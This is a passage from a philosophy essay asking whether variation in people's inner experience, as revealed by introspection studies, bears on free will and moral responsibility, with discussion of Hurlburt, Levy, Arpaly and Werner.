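Russell Hurlburt, who developed the beeper method, is more hopeful. He also distrusts untrained introspection, but thinks that random beeps and careful interviews can correct it. In 2007 he and Schwitzgebel published a book in which they interviewed a young graduate called Melanie about six days of beeps. Hurlburt was inclined to believe her reports and Schwitzgebel to question them. According to Piccinini's review of the book, *Describing Inner Experience?*, Hurlburt wants to check the method one person at a time. For example, a woman called Fran seemed from her reports to have several mental images at once. Hurlburt predicted that she could also keep several conscious activities going at once, and tests confirmed this. He later learned that she watched three televisions at the same time and counted money while holding an unrelated conversation.

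Piccinini finds this convincing and says Schwitzgebel seems to as well. Piccinini adds that in other research, people's reports after a task were generally consistent with what they said during it, although less detailed. So some reports of inner experience deserve trust, particularly those that lead to predictions we can check.

It is hard to see how anyone could check a report that a choice felt undetermined in this way. Suppose Ana says this about her decision, while her brother says only that his decisions don't feel determined. This difference doesn't seem to imply anything about how they decide, remember or react. Horgan and Timmons (2011), in *Introspection and the phenomenology of free will*, discuss whether the beeper method, or asking people to think aloud, could help with such questions. They also consider combining introspection with other evidence, as Hurlburt did with Fran.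 For questions about free will, though, someone would first have to work out what the other evidence could be.

### Free choices without deliberation

The fourth problem is that people may exercise free will when they are not deliberating at all. Some incompatibilists deny this. Campbell thought free will operates only when a person's duty conflicts with her strongest desire. Van Inwagen once argued that we exercise it only when duty or long-term interest conflicts with an immediate desire, or when we have to choose between values we can't measure against each other. Fischer and Ravizza call this view restrictivism, and it implies that most everyday actions are not exercises of free will.

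Dennett finds this consequence so implausible that he counts it against any argument that leads to it. Nahmias agrees that a person can act freely without facing what he calls a "close call". Suppose a shop assistant gives Ana $20 too much in change, and she hands it back without a second thought. If anyone ever deserves credit for an action, Ana seems to deserve some for this one, although she never felt torn.

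The dispute affects what studies of inner experience could show. If restrictivists are right, people will almost never be exercising free will when a random beeper sounds, or when an experiment has them lift a finger whenever they like. If restrictivists are wrong, a survey about tough decisions leaves out most free actions.

### Arguments that depend on everyone feeling the same

Variation is more useful against arguments that start from what everyone experiences. Lehrer could not believe that others lacked the libertarian experience he found in himself, and Harris says that the feeling of freedom disappears when a person pays close enough attention. Each treats his own experience as a guide to what anyone would find. But people who introspect give conflicting reports, even after decades of practice.

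If these people's experiences differ, neither philosopher has described what everyone feels. If their experiences are the same, many people must be describing them wrongly, and neither philosopher has shown that he isn't one of them. This argument doesn't require the reports to be accurate, so Schwitzgebel's doubts don't weaken it. It also doesn't support the view that free will is an illusion, because an argument for free will can fail even if free will exists.

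A libertarian might reply that most people have the experience, but she then needs a reason to think that the majority observe themselves more accurately than the minority. If Harris says that only trained observers count, he needs evidence that training makes people more accurate and doesn't just change what they experience. Schwitzgebel thought that training might protect people from error, but found no solid scientific support for this. Meditators' early W times don't show that they are more accurate, because nobody knows when their intentions really began.

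Variation in inner experience doesn't affect arguments that don't rely on shared experience. The consequence argument is about the past and the laws of nature, and Strawson's Basic Argument is about whether anyone could choose her own character. If either is sound, it applies equally to people who feel free and people who don't. The same goes for the point that nobody can choose a thought before having it.

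### Awareness of what makes an act wrong

Variation in inner experience would matter more if responsibility depended on what a person is conscious of. Levy (2014), in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, argues that it does. On his view, we are responsible for an action only if we are conscious of the facts that make it right or wrong. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, explains that this information must be available to the person, so that an ordinary cue would bring it to mind for use in reasoning, and must already be influencing what she thinks or does. Levy does not require her to have any particular feeling.

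Levy's reason comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes conscious information available to many of its systems at once. A person who is conscious of what she is doing can therefore compare it with all her values and plans. Without consciousness she can only follow well-practiced routines, however complicated. In 1987 a Canadian called Kenneth Parks got up from his couch, drove 23 kilometers to his parents-in-law's home, strangled his father-in-law until he passed out and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. He said he had been sleepwalking, and the court found him not guilty. On Levy's account, Parks could follow the road, but he could not use his values to assess the fact that he was stabbing an innocent person who was begging him to stop.

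Levy draws a similar conclusion about some people who are awake. In one experiment, people rated a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One was streetwise and the other well educated, and the researchers varied which was which. The participants preferred the man either way, and judged whichever quality he had to be more important for the job. Levy thinks they were not directly responsible for the sexism of their choice, because they had consciously considered only the reason they had made up and so had no opportunity to notice that the real cause conflicted with their values.

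People's awareness can differ in this important way, but most of the reported differences in inner experience are of other kinds. If Ana thinks in pictures, she knows that she is breaking her promise just as well as she would if she thought in words. Even if she left to avoid looking after her father and doesn't realize that this was her motive, she still knows about the promise. So on Levy's view her brother can blame her for breaking it, although perhaps not for the hidden motive.

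Differences of a few hundredths of a second in W time matter even less. Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, find it hard to see why a person would have to be conscious of her reasons at the precise moment she forms an intention. They also argue against the claim that the brain settles a choice seven seconds in advance, since nobody could drive a car if people could not respond to anything that happened in the seven seconds before they acted.

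Some philosophers reject Levy's condition. Nomy Arpaly uses the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he ought to turn him in. Huck seems to deserve praise, but he is not conscious that what he does is right. Angela Smith describes a woman who forgets a friend's birthday and seems to deserve blame, although the birthday never crossed her mind. Levy would excuse her unless she was responsible for an earlier failure, such as not writing the date down. Levy's view fits how Ana's brother might treat one missed doctor's appointment, but it is harder to accept for Huck, whose kindness seems to be his own whether or not he approves of it.

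Levy concludes that people are responsible less often than we think, but that his condition still allows for some responsibility. He discusses an experiment in which seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and moaning. Of those in a hurry, 10% stopped to help, compared with 63% of those with plenty of time. Levy thinks that the hurry influenced the students but that they were still aware of what they were doing, so they could be responsible. Caruso has argued that unconscious influences threaten responsibility more than Levy allows. Levy is also a sceptic about responsibility for reasons to do with luck, so a person who meets his condition may still not be free.

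### Feelings that reveal reasons

Levy's condition is about access to information, but Shepherd and Levy also consider whether feelings could matter. The philosopher Preston Werner imagines two people, Norma and Pathos, who see some youths pouring gasoline on a cat. Norma's heart races and the act looks bad to her, but Pathos, who has a disorder of empathy, has no such experience. Werner argues that Norma's experience itself presents the act as bad. If he is right, people who differ in what they feel may also differ in which moral reasons they can see.

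The most plausible way for variation in experience to affect free will seems to be by changing which moral reasons a person recognizes. Fischer and Ravizza require a responsible person to recognize some moral reasons, and a woman who felt nothing when her father was frightened might not realize that his fear was a reason to stay. But she might work it out, or learn it from her brother. Many philosophers doubt that we can perceive badness at all, since a shooting in self-defense can look just like a murder. To find out whether her lack of feeling reduced her control, we would have to see whether she acted differently when her father's needs changed.

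Suppose, again with invented figures, that researchers did this kind of work on a simpler ability and found that 10% of people are very bad at stopping what they are doing when they get a reason to stop. Suppose also that 80% of these people, but only 20% of everyone else, say that their urges take them by surprise. The Bayes factor for such a report would be 4, and the probability that someone who gives it has the problem would rise from 10% to about 31%. A doctor would want to know this, and a court might too.

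Sceptics, libertarians and compatibilists could all accept this result, because it is about one woman's self-control, not about whether anybody deserves blame in a deterministic world. Her report would also be useful only until someone directly tested how well she can stop. The researchers needed that test to discover the 80% and the 20%, and a court that gave it to her would have little need to ask what her urges feel like.
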